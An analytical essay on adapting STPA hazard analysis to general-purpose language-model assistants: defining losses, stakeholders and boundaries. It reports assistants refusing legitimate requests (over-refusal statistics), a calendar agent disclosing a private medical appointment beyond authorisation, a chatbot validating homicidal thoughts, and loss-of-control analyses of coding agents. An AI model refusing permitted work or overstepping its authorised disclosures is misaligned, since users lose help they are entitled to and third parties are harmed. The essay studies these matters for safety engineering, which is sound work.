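# Defining losses, hazards and system boundaries for general-purpose language-model assistants

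## The first step of system-theoretic hazard analysis and what an open-ended assistant changes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for working out how a system could cause harm and what must stay true of the system to prevent it. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it, and engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry use it widely. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) reports that government bodies and large companies have begun to require it. Researchers have also started applying it to AI. One awkward case is the general-purpose assistant, a product built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that accepts open-ended requests and has no single fixed task.

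In the first step of STPA, before drawing any diagrams, analysts define which outcomes they want to prevent, which system they are analyzing and which conditions of that system are dangerous. The rest of the method depends on these definitions. Most of them are fairly obvious for an aircraft, but few are for an assistant.

### Safety as a control problem

Older methods of hazard analysis split a system into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the estimates. This works well for accidents caused by parts breaking, but many accidents have other causes. The standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed although no component had failed. Thomas (2024) goes through the accident step by step in *STPA Introduction*. The landing legs deployed during the descent, as planned. Sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration, which was within their specification, and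 sent a brief signal to the computer, as designed. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines, as specified. The lander was still some 40 metres up, and it hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour.

Software, which does not wear out as a valve does, makes accidents of this kind more common. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software usually contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that behaviour is unsafe. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that the same is true of AI, since a model can operate just as its developers trained it to and still bring about a hazard.

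STPA therefore treats safety as a matter of controlling the whole system, and component failure is only one way to lose that control. A controller, which may be a person or software, acts on a process and gets feedback from it. The controller's actions depend on its model of the process's current state. Problems start when that model is wrong, as it was when the lander's computer registered that the spacecraft had landed. Control here includes interlocks and backup parts, as well as training, operating procedures, regulation and insurance.

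The method has four steps:

1. Analysts define the purpose of the analysis, meaning the losses to prevent, the system and its boundary, and the hazards.
2. They model the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what and with which feedback.
3. They go through each control action and identify unsafe control actions, the cases in which giving a command, withholding it or mistiming it would lead to a hazard.
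4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe command might not take effect.

In their handbook for the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out that the second and third steps are done the same way whether the concern is safety, security or privacy. The first step is the only one in which analysts choose what the analysis is about.

### The four parts of the first step

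Analysts first identify losses. Leveson and Thomas write that a loss "involves something of value to stakeholders" and can be anything those stakeholders find unacceptable. Their examples include death and injury, damaged property, pollution, a failed mission, a damaged reputation and leaked information. Analysts compile the list by asking stakeholders what they value and restating each answer as a loss, which raises the question of whom to ask. A loss should not name its own cause, so "brake failure" does not belong on the list, though it may well lead to a loss.

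Hazards come next, but the analyst must first define the system. Formally, a system is a set of components that act together towards "some common goal, objective, or end". The analyst chooses the system's boundary and is advised to put inside it whatever the designers have some control over. Everything else is the environment. A hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions in it, that will lead to a loss given some worst-case set of conditions in the environment.

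The handbook's example of a nuclear power plant shows why the definition has two halves. An accident at the plant kills people only if the plant releases radioactive material, there is a population nearby, and the wind blows toward it. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, and they may have had no say in where the population lives. The release is therefore the hazard, the wind and the population are part of the environment, and the deaths are the loss. The release is a hazard even if the wind carries the material away from everyone and no loss occurs, because the analysis assumes worst-case conditions in the environment.

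From a hazard it is a short step to a system-level constraint, which is a condition the system must satisfy, or a behaviour it must show, to prevent the hazard. The analyst simply inverts the hazard. Aircraft separation is the handbook's main example:

| Part | Entry | Traces to |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | L-1: loss of life or injury to people | What stakeholders value |
| Hazard | H-1: aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight | L-1, and also loss of the vehicle, the mission and customer satisfaction |
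| Constraint | SC-1: aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards from other aircraft and objects | H-1 |

A second constraint covers violations of SC-1. If two aircraft come too close, something must detect it and act before they collide. Neither constraint specifies a device. A collision-avoidance system might satisfy the second, but writing that system into the constraint this early would rule out alternatives nobody had yet considered.

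The last part, refining the hazards, is optional, and Leveson and Thomas recommend it mainly for large or complex projects. The analyst takes a hazard, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground, and asks what someone would need to control to prevent it. In this example, they would need to control deceleration, acceleration and steering, which together yield ten sub-hazards. One is insufficient deceleration on landing, during a rejected takeoff or while taxiing. Its constraint is much more specific than SC-1. It requires the aircraft to slow down within a set number of seconds and at a set minimum rate, and engineers fill in the figures.

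### What a general-purpose assistant changes

System-theoretic hazard analysis does not require a physical process, so the difficulty in applying it to an assistant does not come from the assistant producing text. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) lists Google Maps among the method's uses, where what is controlled is "pure data rather than a physical process".

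*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) works through the first step for an online service. The losses it lists are loss of revenue, brand trust or legal compliance, and injury or death. One hazard is that the service delivers outdated or inaccurate data. Inverting that hazard gives the constraint that the data must be accurate and current. A second constraint requires the service's operators to tell the customer and the incident team when the data are not. This reasoning from losses to constraints works for a service with a defined job, such as a map, where "inaccurate" has a definite meaning because the map can be compared with the road.

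A general-purpose assistant has no fixed mission from which to derive its losses. The definition of a system assumes a common goal, but an assistant's goal is whatever the user asks for next. The aviation list needs "loss of mission" because without it the safest aircraft would be one that never took off. Likewise, an assistant that refused every request would do very well against a list containing only harms, and it is hard to write an entry that counts those refusals as a loss when nobody can say what the mission was.

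The problem is clearest when a general-purpose assistant is compared with an agent that has a mission. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes and emails the people affected. The user values privacy and the other people at a meeting value timely notice, so the losses include a leak of private information and a delay in hearing of changes. Two requirements follow easily: emails must leave out private details unless the user has authorised them, and the agent must promptly tell everyone else invited when it changes an event. The researchers chose a narrow agent because the wide scope of a general-purpose one makes precise safety requirements hard to state. They do not test this claim, but it is easy to believe, because without a specific task there is no obvious list of people to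 ask or of things they would mind losing.

*ARGOS (2026)*, a paper on robots that take instructions in ordinary language, objects that existing tools for automated hazard analysis start from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" or "lift". When users can ask for anything, the risk depends on the request, and no list written in advance can cover every request. The paper is arguing for its own alternative and concerns robots, but its objection also applies to assistants because it rests on open-ended instructions rather than physical movement.

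Another difference is that whether an assistant's hazard leads to a loss usually depends on a person, where at the nuclear plant it depended on the wind. If an assistant gives the wrong dose for a medicine, no loss occurs until somebody reads the answer, believes it and takes the pills. A pharmacist would spot the error but a worried parent might not, so the same answer can lead to a loss in one case and not in the other.

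STPA can account for mistaken beliefs. Leveson's example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, where operators raised the heat during a restart because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. Nobody had told them how fast the temperature was rising. But they misjudged a physical quantity that instruments can measure, and they were a small group whom the company had selected and could have trained, whereas anyone can use an assistant. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) observes that trained specialists operate traditional safety-critical software, while many people who use AI tools don't accurately understand what the tools can and cannot do.

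The person who holds the false belief does not have to be the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* notes that malicious actors have already used AI-generated content to deceive and defraud people, and these victims may never have used the assistant themselves.

Some harms also seem to come from the conversational form. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots? (2026)* compares five classes of AI system and links only one, chatbots built on large language models, strongly to every category of harm. Task-specific AI largely avoids the harms that arise from the interface and from the relationship between user and system. The paper uses this comparison to justify its focus on chatbots, so the comparison is better read as a considered classification than as a measurement. Still, it suggests that an analyst who borrows a list of losses from a narrower AI product will miss some that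 apply to a general-purpose assistant.

Belief usually plays a role in a loss, but an assistant with tools can cause one without persuading anybody. In one example from Doshi and colleagues, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The calendar agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues.

People also disagree about what counts as harm. Such disagreement was rare for the technologies around which STPA developed, since everyone agrees that an aircraft that could crash is unsafe. Rismani and colleagues write that harms from AI are "diverse, contested, and often context-dependent". For example, people may disagree about whether an assistant that declines to discuss a user's symptoms has protected the user or withheld the help they came for.

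The three analyses by Rismani and colleagues give some idea of how much losses can vary between systems. For a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, the first loss listed is death or injury to the infants. For image generators that artists use to make storyboards, the listed losses are of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. None of these involves physical injury, and most are open to long dispute in a way that the death or injury of an infant is not. Rismani and colleagues report that the third step of STPA carried over to AI with minimal modification, whereas the first needed "a substantive reinterpretation". The evidence is thin, because one researcher carried out all three analyses and none covered a language-model assistant. But the image generator is the closest of the three to an assistant, since it is open to almost any use, and its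 losses differ most from the traditional list.

Two competent teams may produce different lists of losses and hazards even without open disagreement. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA to coding agents inside an AI company. It states that identifying losses and drawing boundaries require interpretation, and that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly produce different hazards. It treats this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make such judgements open to inspection.

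### Why mistakes in the first step spread

Every later result in STPA traces back to these lists. A loss scenario explains an unsafe control action, which is linked to the hazard it leads to, and the hazard is linked to its losses. Analysts can therefore rank hundreds of findings by the importance of the losses involved. However, because the later steps build on these lists, they don't provide an independent check on them.

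Suppose the calendar agent's analysts had thought only of the people invited to meetings and never asked what the user might lose. They would have listed delay as a loss but not privacy. The only remaining requirement would be prompt notice of any change, which the email disclosing the medical appointment satisfies. When the analysts examined the command to send an email in the third step, they would have no hazard to link the disclosure to, and the agent would pass.

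Vague losses and hazards cause a different problem. Leveson and Thomas warn against hazards like "aircraft experiences unsafe flight", and report that analysts who wrote them struggled with the rest of the analysis and missed important cases. A loss as broad as "harm to users" would have a similar effect on the analysis of an assistant, because almost every finding would trace to it and the ranking would no longer distinguish between findings.

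Thomas and Young audited a government-funded STPA project that had run for several years and found that the team had used STPA's terms without carrying out most of the activities behind them. They scored the project on 70 items from the SAE standard, and 57 got zero. The standard appeared only in March 2025, which partly excuses the team, and the findings cover the whole method, not the first step in particular.

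Analysts are expected to go back and correct the lists as they find gaps. Thomas and colleagues had listed four hazards for their online service when, in the third step, they considered an engineer rolling the software back to an earlier version even though the current one was causing no harm. That looked like a mistake, but none of the four hazards clearly covered it, so they proposed a fifth, that the service cannot maintain its release schedule. They could find this gap because they already recognized that a needless rollback was bad. A missing loss is harder to catch this way, especially if it would affect someone who isn't taking part in the analysis.

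## Choosing whose losses count

Which losses an analysis includes depends largely on whom the analysts ask. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to start by listing the stakeholders, such as users, producers, customers and operators. The analysts then restate what each stakeholder values as a loss. For example, a supply of electricity becomes loss of power generation. They also record their assumptions, including any losses they decided to exclude.

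The handbook defines losses broadly but says little about who decides which ones count. Management, regulators or customers may define the losses that the analysis considers, but bystanders don't belong to any of these groups. Who decides matters more for an assistant than for an aircraft because an assistant's stakeholders are more likely to disagree about what counts as harm.

### Working through the calendar agent

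Doshi and colleagues analyze a calendar agent that is small enough to take through the whole procedure. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. In the example of the leaked medical appointment, the user had agreed to move a meeting with Bob to 3 p.m., but nobody had asked about the explanation sent to colleagues.

Doshi and colleagues distinguish direct stakeholders, such as the user, from indirect ones, such as the other people at the meeting. They ask what each group values and invert the answers:

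| Stakeholder | What they value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| User | Privacy | Private information leaks |
| Other people at the meeting | Timely communication | They hear late about a change |
| User | A dependable calendar | The agent deletes or overwrites a critical event |
| User's employer | Important meetings taking place | The agent moves a high-priority meeting by mistake |

Only the first two rows are taken directly from the paper. The other two start from risks mentioned elsewhere in the paper and identify someone who would mind them. This adds the employer, whom the paper does not name as a stakeholder. If a known risk matters to nobody on the list of stakeholders, the list is probably too short.

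Doshi and colleagues work out which behaviours could cause each loss, then decide which losses are important enough to address. Analysts who drop a loss at this point should record it as an exclusion, so that later readers can tell it was judged minor rather than overlooked.

The indirect stakeholders of a calendar agent are easy to identify because their names are in the invitation. Those of a general-purpose assistant change with the request. They might include a tenant when a landlord asks for help with an eviction letter, or a child when a parent asks about a dose of medicine. Analysts can list these people in advance only by role, such as the person who receives a message, the person a question is about, and anyone who depends on the user getting a correct answer.

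### Where a fuller list comes from

People value far more than any analysis could protect, so asking them what they value is not enough to produce a usable list of losses. Rismani and colleagues turned their three case studies into a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), first posted in October 2024. PHASE gives analysts three categories of loss to check. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones: death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses occur when the system falls short of expectations, or when a person or organisation loses money or reputation. Sociotechnical losses are harms to individuals and groups that fit neither category, such as a loss of privacy or justice.

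| System | Safety-critical | Performance-related | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning for premature babies | Death or injury of the infants | Time; the physician's reputation | Patient privacy |
| Automated insulin injection | Death or injury of the patient | Efficiency; money | Quality of life (comfort and autonomy) |
| Image generator for storyboards | None | Efficiency; quality; reputation | Creativity; diversity; accessibility |

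Only two of these 14 losses are safety-critical, so a team that considered only that traditional category would have missed the other 12. But the categories sort losses by kind, not by who bears them. The insulin entry is "loss of money", which could mean the patient's money or the manufacturer's, and those call for different protections.

The lists also reflect who took part. For the storyboarding case, the lead researcher interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15, drawn from developers of image generators and artists who use them. No loss on the resulting list clearly belongs to artists whose pictures were used to train the models, or to people shown in the images. In the sepsis case, the supplementary material lists parents as stakeholders, but no loss is specific to them.

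Rismani and colleagues recommend three further sources: published taxonomies of harm, regulation for the industry concerned, and participatory research with the communities affected. They write that company policy and ad hoc conversations among a few invited people currently shape which harms practitioners try to prevent. A taxonomy lets the analyst start from harms that others have documented. The guideline's taxonomy has five groups: representational harms (such as demeaning a social group), allocative harms (withholding resources or opportunities), worse service for some people, harms between individuals, and harms to society at large. Regulation adds losses that the developer must avoid even if no stakeholder mentioned them. Participatory research can find harms that appear only when people live with a system and that purely technical tests miss.

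None of this guarantees a good list. The guideline's worked example is COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The example lists four losses, which are the vendor's reputation, justice, the judge's credibility and privacy. It omits the defendant's liberty, unless "justice" is read to include it. Rismani and colleagues accept that PHASE cannot force an analyst to be exhaustive. They argue that an explicit list at least lets people challenge omissions, which is true as long as those people can see the list.

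STPA teams usually consult insiders such as designers, managers and operators, but there is some evidence of what outsiders contribute. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) analysed Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. They also consulted two members of staff from a municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, and two from civil society organisations. These outsiders asked how the city handled complaints and what its risk assessments had found. Their questions informed an analysis whose losses include denial of benefits and being unable to contest a decision. A caseworker might never notice the second loss, although a claimant would feel it at once.

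de Troya and colleagues report that the city's public register of algorithms would not have been enough to find these problems. That is a fairly low bar, because the comparison is not with an STPA that insiders carried out alone. The participants also only helped to map the system, while the researchers wrote the losses, and no benefit claimants took part. The ombudsman's staff added least to the map. One of them explained that their work is about "the human interest", whereas the map took the system's point of view. This may mean that the researchers brought them in at the wrong step. People who spend their days hearing how citizens get hurt probably have more to offer a list of losses than a control diagram.

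The developer of an assistant cannot hold a workshop with all its users, let alone with everyone those users write to. It could realistically consult intermediaries instead, such as patient groups, consumer organisations and charities that support victims of fraud.

### The developer's losses and everyone else's

Another way to keep the list manageable is to take a single stakeholder's point of view. Carlucci and colleagues do this in their analysis of coding agents inside an AI company. They define losses as the developer and its executives would see them and arrive at six:

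1. intellectual property or proprietary information
2. the integrity of the company's ethical standards and safety policies
3. reputation
4. revenue or shareholder value
5. regulatory compliance or legal standing
6. human control over the company's infrastructure and code

Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left loss of life off the list. They assign it to society, which they treat as a higher-level stakeholder affected by the developer's outputs. The levels are connected. If someone steals a model, the developer loses intellectual property and society may face uncontrolled proliferation. But Carlucci and colleagues argue that mixing the two levels would blur the system boundary and make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements". They acknowledge that the developer's perspective appears to understate the stakes.

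An analyst can add loss of life without moving the boundary, so the argument about the boundary is weaker than it looks. In STPA, a hazard must be a state of the system, but a loss need not be. Leveson and Thomas say explicitly that losses can involve parts of the environment that the designer does not control, as the deaths in the nuclear plant example did.

The developer-level list is also diffuse. All eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues identify trace to loss of reputation, and seven trace to loss of human control. Such broad losses, like "harm to users", do little to help rank the findings.

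Still, their choice is easier to defend for an internal coding agent than for a consumer product. Most people who deal with the agent are employees, and the chain of events from a bad code change to somebody's death is usually long. If an analyst used the same six losses for a public assistant, the list would leave out the people the assistant harmed. Suppose the assistant helps a swindler empty a pensioner's bank account. The analysis would not count the pensioner's lost savings, only the fraud's effect on the developer's reputation, revenue or legal standing. If nobody connected the fraud with the assistant, it would do the developer no harm, so the analysis would give it almost no weight.

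Barrett and colleagues instead give large-scale examples of losses, such as human extinction, economic collapse and authoritarian control, although they allow for any other undesirable harm. An analyst who worked only from those examples would overlook the pensioner too.

A simple remedy is to record who bears each loss. "Loss of savings (the person defrauded)" and "loss of revenue (the developer)" are then separate entries at separate levels, and a single hazard can trace to both. The list is longer, but it keeps the levels apart, as Carlucci and colleagues wanted, without leaving out anyone who bears a loss.

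### Losses that pull against each other

Once several stakeholders are on the list, preventing one loss may cause another. In the calendar example, privacy and timely notice are mostly compatible. Bob needs to know that the meeting is now at 3 p.m. but not why, so one carefully worded email prevents both losses. They conflict when the agent cannot tell whether a detail is private. Under the design that Doshi and colleagues propose, the system can then ask the user to confirm, but Bob has to wait for the reply. Asking about everything would not help, because people who get too many such requests stop paying attention to them.

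Protection and autonomy are harder to reconcile, since both may matter to the same person. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025), who heads OpenAI, acknowledges that some of the company's principles conflict and explains how it has decided between them. The resulting rule, stated in OpenAI's teen safety blueprint for Japan, is that safety comes before privacy and freedom of use for young users. Adults get more latitude. According to CADE's *OpenAI explains approach to privacy, freedom, and teen safety*, the assistant avoids flirtatious talk and discussions of self-harm with teenagers, and the company may contact parents or the authorities if there is an imminent risk.

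This is a ranking of losses, which STPA allows. But the ranking changes with the user's age, which the company has to estimate with a prediction system or, in some cases, check against an identity document. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager loses some freedom, and has to give up some privacy to correct the error by showing a document. Following the ranking can also lead to the loss it is meant to prevent. If a teenager's parents are the source of the danger, contacting them could result in the teenager being injured. Analysts therefore need to keep the lower-ranked losses on the list so that they notice when protective measures cause them.

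### Whether refusing help is a loss

An assistant that refuses a legitimate request deprives somebody of something they value, which can be a loss under the handbook's definition. At least one developer, Anthropic, agrees in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its description of how it wants its assistant, Claude, to behave. Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe and that the risk of too much caution is just as real as the risk of harm. Anthropic has a commercial reason to take this view because it sells access to Claude, but there is independent evidence that assistants refuse legitimate users.

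*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in defending computer systems. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all were legitimate. The rate was 19.5% for a model built with a focus on safety and 6.6% for an open-source one. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. A refusal doesn't always cause a loss, because a defender can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but a defender in the middle of an attack may not have time to do either.

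Models that score well on safety also tend to refuse more harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 leading systems in which the rank correlation between the two was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. This correlation does not prove that safety training must cause needless refusals, but an analyst who looked only at the safety scores would choose a cautious model without seeing how often it refuses harmless requests.

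*Blind Refusal* concerns a more contested kind of request, in which a user wants help getting around a rule. It argues that a model makes a moral error if it refuses without considering whether the rule is just, whether the authority behind it is legitimate and whether it applies fairly. If that is right, some of these refusals are losses to the user. But whoever made the rule is also a stakeholder, and will often see it as a loss when the model helps someone get around it. Analysts can record both losses in STPA, but the method cannot determine whether the rule should be obeyed.

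This loss is better recorded as "a person goes without help they legitimately needed" than as "the assistant refuses". Refusing is a behaviour, and treating it as a loss would count against the assistant even when it declined to help build a bomb. The better wording also leaves room for refusals that still do some good. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that prompting models to acknowledge the user's underlying need and suggest constructive alternatives improved the quality of their refusals by 28.1% over a generic prompt. The models still refused what they should. The study measured how well the responses met criteria drawn from psychology, not whether users were better off. Even so, the result suggests that an assistant can sometimes withhold what a user asked for and still meet part of the need behind the request.

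Analysts also need to estimate roughly how large this loss is. For cybersecurity, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes combining estimates of how much an answer could improve a system's defences and how often legitimate users ask for such help. Analysts can also consider technical difficulty, because an answer to a difficult question gives defenders with less expertise an ability they would otherwise lack. The proposal adds up benefits across all users and requests, which is reasonable for setting a general policy but gives little weight to someone with a rare and urgent need. The analyst may therefore want to list that person's loss separately.

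### Who settles the conflicts

The handbook allows stakeholders to rank losses but has no rule for resolving disagreements about the ranking, so the company that builds or offers the assistant decides by default. Doshi and colleagues describe developers tailoring their policies to the risks they are prepared to accept, but in the calendar example, the user and the other people at the meeting bear those risks. OpenAI consulted experts on its policy for teenagers and, as CADE notes, accepted that not everyone would agree with the result. If a company publishes its reasons for a ranking, people can object to them, but they still have no vote on the ranking.

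The user can settle some conflicts. The calendar agent may disclose a private detail if the user explicitly authorises it, because the privacy is the user's to give up. But the user has no right to waive Bob's interest in hearing about the change. An adult can reasonably decide how much protection to trade for autonomy when nobody else is at risk, but a child may not be able to.

When a loss falls on someone outside the conversation, neither the user nor the developer is a neutral judge of it. Legislators and regulators can step in, for instance by defining harms so severe that a developer must address them regardless of how it ranks them. For less severe harms, who judges depends on which institutions exist. In the Dutch city that de Troya and colleagues studied, aldermen decide whether to approve a system such as Avola, and they report to the city council. The council also appoints the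 ombudsman, and the city must cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. Civil society organisations have no formal authority and can only apply pressure.

A claimant who thinks the city has its priorities wrong can therefore complain to people who answer to an elected council. Someone harmed through a commercial assistant often has no comparable body to complain to, and may not even know that a ranking exists. For these products, the record of exclusions should name the person who approved each exclusion and the people who would bear the loss.

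## Defining informational, psychological and financial losses

Analysts who list "loss of life" will agree on whether it has happened without having to judge its severity. They may disagree about an entry such as "psychological harm", since one analyst might count a distressing evening and another only a stay in hospital. Two teams could therefore write the same entry and still protect people from different things.

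### What a loss statement needs

A usable statement of a non-physical loss specifies who is harmed, what changes for them, how severe or lasting the change must be to count as a loss, and over what period analysts judge it.

Incident monitoring, which tracks harms after a product's release, offers a template for most of this. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject, O is the opportunity (whatever exposes the subject to harm), R is the risk event and T is the timeframe. A loss statement can leave out the opportunity, because the hazards describe how the system becomes involved. But it needs an explicit severity threshold, which the template does not separate from the risk event.

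The thresholds and periods in these examples are illustrative:

| Vague entry | Who bears it | What changes | Threshold | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | The person who acts on an answer, or someone in their care | Their health gets worse | They need medical treatment | The month after they act |
| Privacy breach | The person the information is about | Someone they would not have told learns it | Any detail about health, sex or money | From the moment the recipient can read it |
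| Emotional dependence | The user | They neglect relationships or obligations | They have tried to cut down and failed | Three months |
| Financial harm | The account holder | They lose money in a purchase they did not authorise | Any sum they cannot recover | Until the dispute closes |

Whether an analyst detects a loss can depend on the period examined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. An analyst who looked at one consultation at a time would miss this loss because it appears only over months. The person harmed may be a patient who is seen when the AI is unavailable.

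A definition can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a question about teenagers who die by suicide with a chatbot's assistance. Few reports would match it fully, but many would match only in part, such as those involving adults or attempted suicides. A high ratio of partial to full matches suggests that the definition excludes cases the analyst cares about.

### From a false statement to damage

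A false statement causes a loss only if someone believes it, acts on it and is harmed as a result. Suppose a tenant asks how long they have to appeal against an eviction, and the assistant answers 30 days when the law allows ten. The tenant believes the answer, waits three weeks and loses the home. The loss might have been avoided if the tenant had checked with an advice centre or appealed the next day anyway, or if the court had accepted a late appeal.

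The loss is the tenant's home. The false answer is a state of the system, so it is a hazard. Whether the tenant believes it and whether the court is lenient depend on conditions in the environment. If the analysts listed "the assistant states something false" as a loss, a wrong film release date would count the same as a wrong appeal date. They would also have to count the falsehoods in a short story a user requested.

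There is good evidence that what an assistant states can influence what users believe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. In one experiment, 2,784 people doing an annotation task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. In another study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those the model suggested. Neither result shows that damage followed, and the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the outcome. But analysts using STPA assume worst-case conditions, so they only need to establish that some users could plausibly believe a wrong answer and act on it.

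One objection is that deceiving people wrongs them even if nothing else happens. The report on AI safety counts "authenticity" as part of autonomy, meaning that a person's values and motives are their own and not the product of manipulation or deception. A stakeholder who values authenticity can add its loss to the list, and the chain then ends at the person's belief. This makes more sense for a campaign that deceives people to change their votes than for the film's release date, so the entry should name the manipulation it covers.

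### When disclosure is the loss

Disclosing private information is an exception to the chain. When the calendar agent emails colleagues about a user's medical appointment, the user loses privacy as soon as the colleagues read the message. This loss does not require anyone to form a false belief or act on the information, and a correction would not help because the information is true.

Stuart Shapiro of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, adapted STPA for such cases under the name STPA-Priv. Snyder (2016) explains the changes in *Privacy Risk Analysis Based on System Control Structures*. STPA-Priv replaces the term "loss" with "adverse consequences" because "loss" is less useful for privacy than for safety. Analysts must also choose a framework that defines privacy harm before they list any consequences, because several competing frameworks exist.

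Snyder's example is a smart television that recognises what is on its screen. The manufacturer combines the viewing data with other information to send advertisements to devices that share the television's internet address. Snyder uses a framework from the legal scholar Ryan Calo, which separates subjective harm (the perception of unwanted surveillance) from objective harm (forced or unanticipated use of personal information). The analysis therefore covers a household member who did not choose the programmes but sees related advertisements on a phone and feels watched. A framework limited to leaked data would probably miss this person.

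Mindermann, Riedel and colleagues (2017), in *Exploratory Study of the Privacy Extension for System Theoretic Process Analysis*, applied the method to a smartphone game for children with diabetes. The game records each child's blood sugar and location. Using a published catalogue of privacy threats, the researchers derived 12 adverse consequences. One is that the insurance company has access to detailed blood-sugar values, whether or not it raises anyone's premium. This could happen if the exported therapy data include the values, or if a family returns the device without wiping it.

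Whether sharing information is a loss depends on who receives it. The physician in this example needs the blood-sugar values but should see the child's whereabouts only in an emergency. Urban planners need to know which places affect health, but nothing that identifies a patient. The definition of a disclosure loss should therefore specify the information, the person it concerns and the recipient. Analysts of a general-purpose assistant cannot list every combination, but they can describe the recipient as someone the person would not have told. Mindermann and colleagues applied STPA-Priv to a single scenario, which shows that the method can produce such entries but not that it finds more of them than rival methods do.

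Shapiro (2021), in *Time to Modernize Privacy Risk Assessment*, criticises assessments that describe harm to people's privacy only as a breach of privacy procedure. For an assistant, "the user did not consent" would be such an entry. It leaves out the harm to a user who clicks through a consent form and is then dismayed at what colleagues learn. Shapiro adds that assessments seldom consider knock-on effects. If an insurer used the user's blood-sugar values to refuse cover, the refusal would be a further loss that needed its own entry.

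### What carries over from psychological safety in vehicles

The most developed adaptation of STPA to psychological harm is *AV-PsySafe* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2024), which concerns people in self-driving cars. It starts from psychological stakes, such as feeling safe or trusting the car, and derives losses from their violation. It defines a psychological loss as any unacceptable psychological harm that stakeholders suffer from interacting with the system.

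They also introduce the Psychological Safety Integrity Level (PsySIL), modelled on a rating that the car industry uses for physical hazards. It runs from A to D and sets how strictly engineers must meet a safety goal. It has three inputs:

- **Severity** depends on how long the effect lasts, from a raised heart rate (short term) through psychosomatic symptoms (medium term) to depression (long term).
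- **Exposure** is the probability of being in a situation where the fault could do harm.
- **Controllability** is how easily the car can avoid causing the harm or the person can cope with it.

In the worked example, a braking fault makes a car swerve as it changes lanes. Lane changes are common, so exposure is high, but the stress is moderate and the situation is easy to control. The fault is therefore rated level A, the least strict. If the harm were long-term and the situation hard to control, the rating would be level D.

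*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the stakes to trust, perceived control, predictability and perceived support. It rates the severity of each loss, with surprise at the lowest level and shock at the highest. Some of its judgements look unsettled. Fear or anxiety gets the highest rating when it comes from a loss of perceived safety or control, but only the middle one when it comes from unpredictability. The hazard "unexpected driving behaviour" is not traced to loss of predictability, which seems the most obvious link. The paper tests the framework on a single scenario and says that it needs more varied cases and expert review.

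Analysts studying an assistant can reuse the step from stakes to losses and the grading of severity by duration, but the four stakes fit assistants less well. A passenger who loses trust in the car has suffered a loss, but a user can be harmed by trusting an assistant too much. Someone who finds a chatbot trustworthy, predictable, supportive and easy to control would have no loss on this list, even if they had stopped seeing their friends. The list for an assistant needs to include losses in the person's life outside the conversation.

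Another difficulty is that harm from conversation often builds up gradually. The 2024 framework is best suited to immediate harm, such as fright at sudden braking, although its designers intend it to be adaptable to long-term risks. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which a chatbot validated someone's thoughts of homicide over more than 5,000 messages. Rating any one of those replies would miss most of the problem.

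The 2024 framework also assumes that people are within an average range of psychological states. Applied to an assistant, that assumption would exclude many of the people at greatest risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies suggesting that existing vulnerabilities lead people to use AI more heavily and that chatbots might amplify delusional thinking in people already prone to it.

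The exposure rating is also a problem, because at its lowest level even long-term harm that is difficult to control gets only level A. That may be reasonable for one driver, but when an assistant has hundreds of millions of users, a situation that is rare for each user can still affect very many people.

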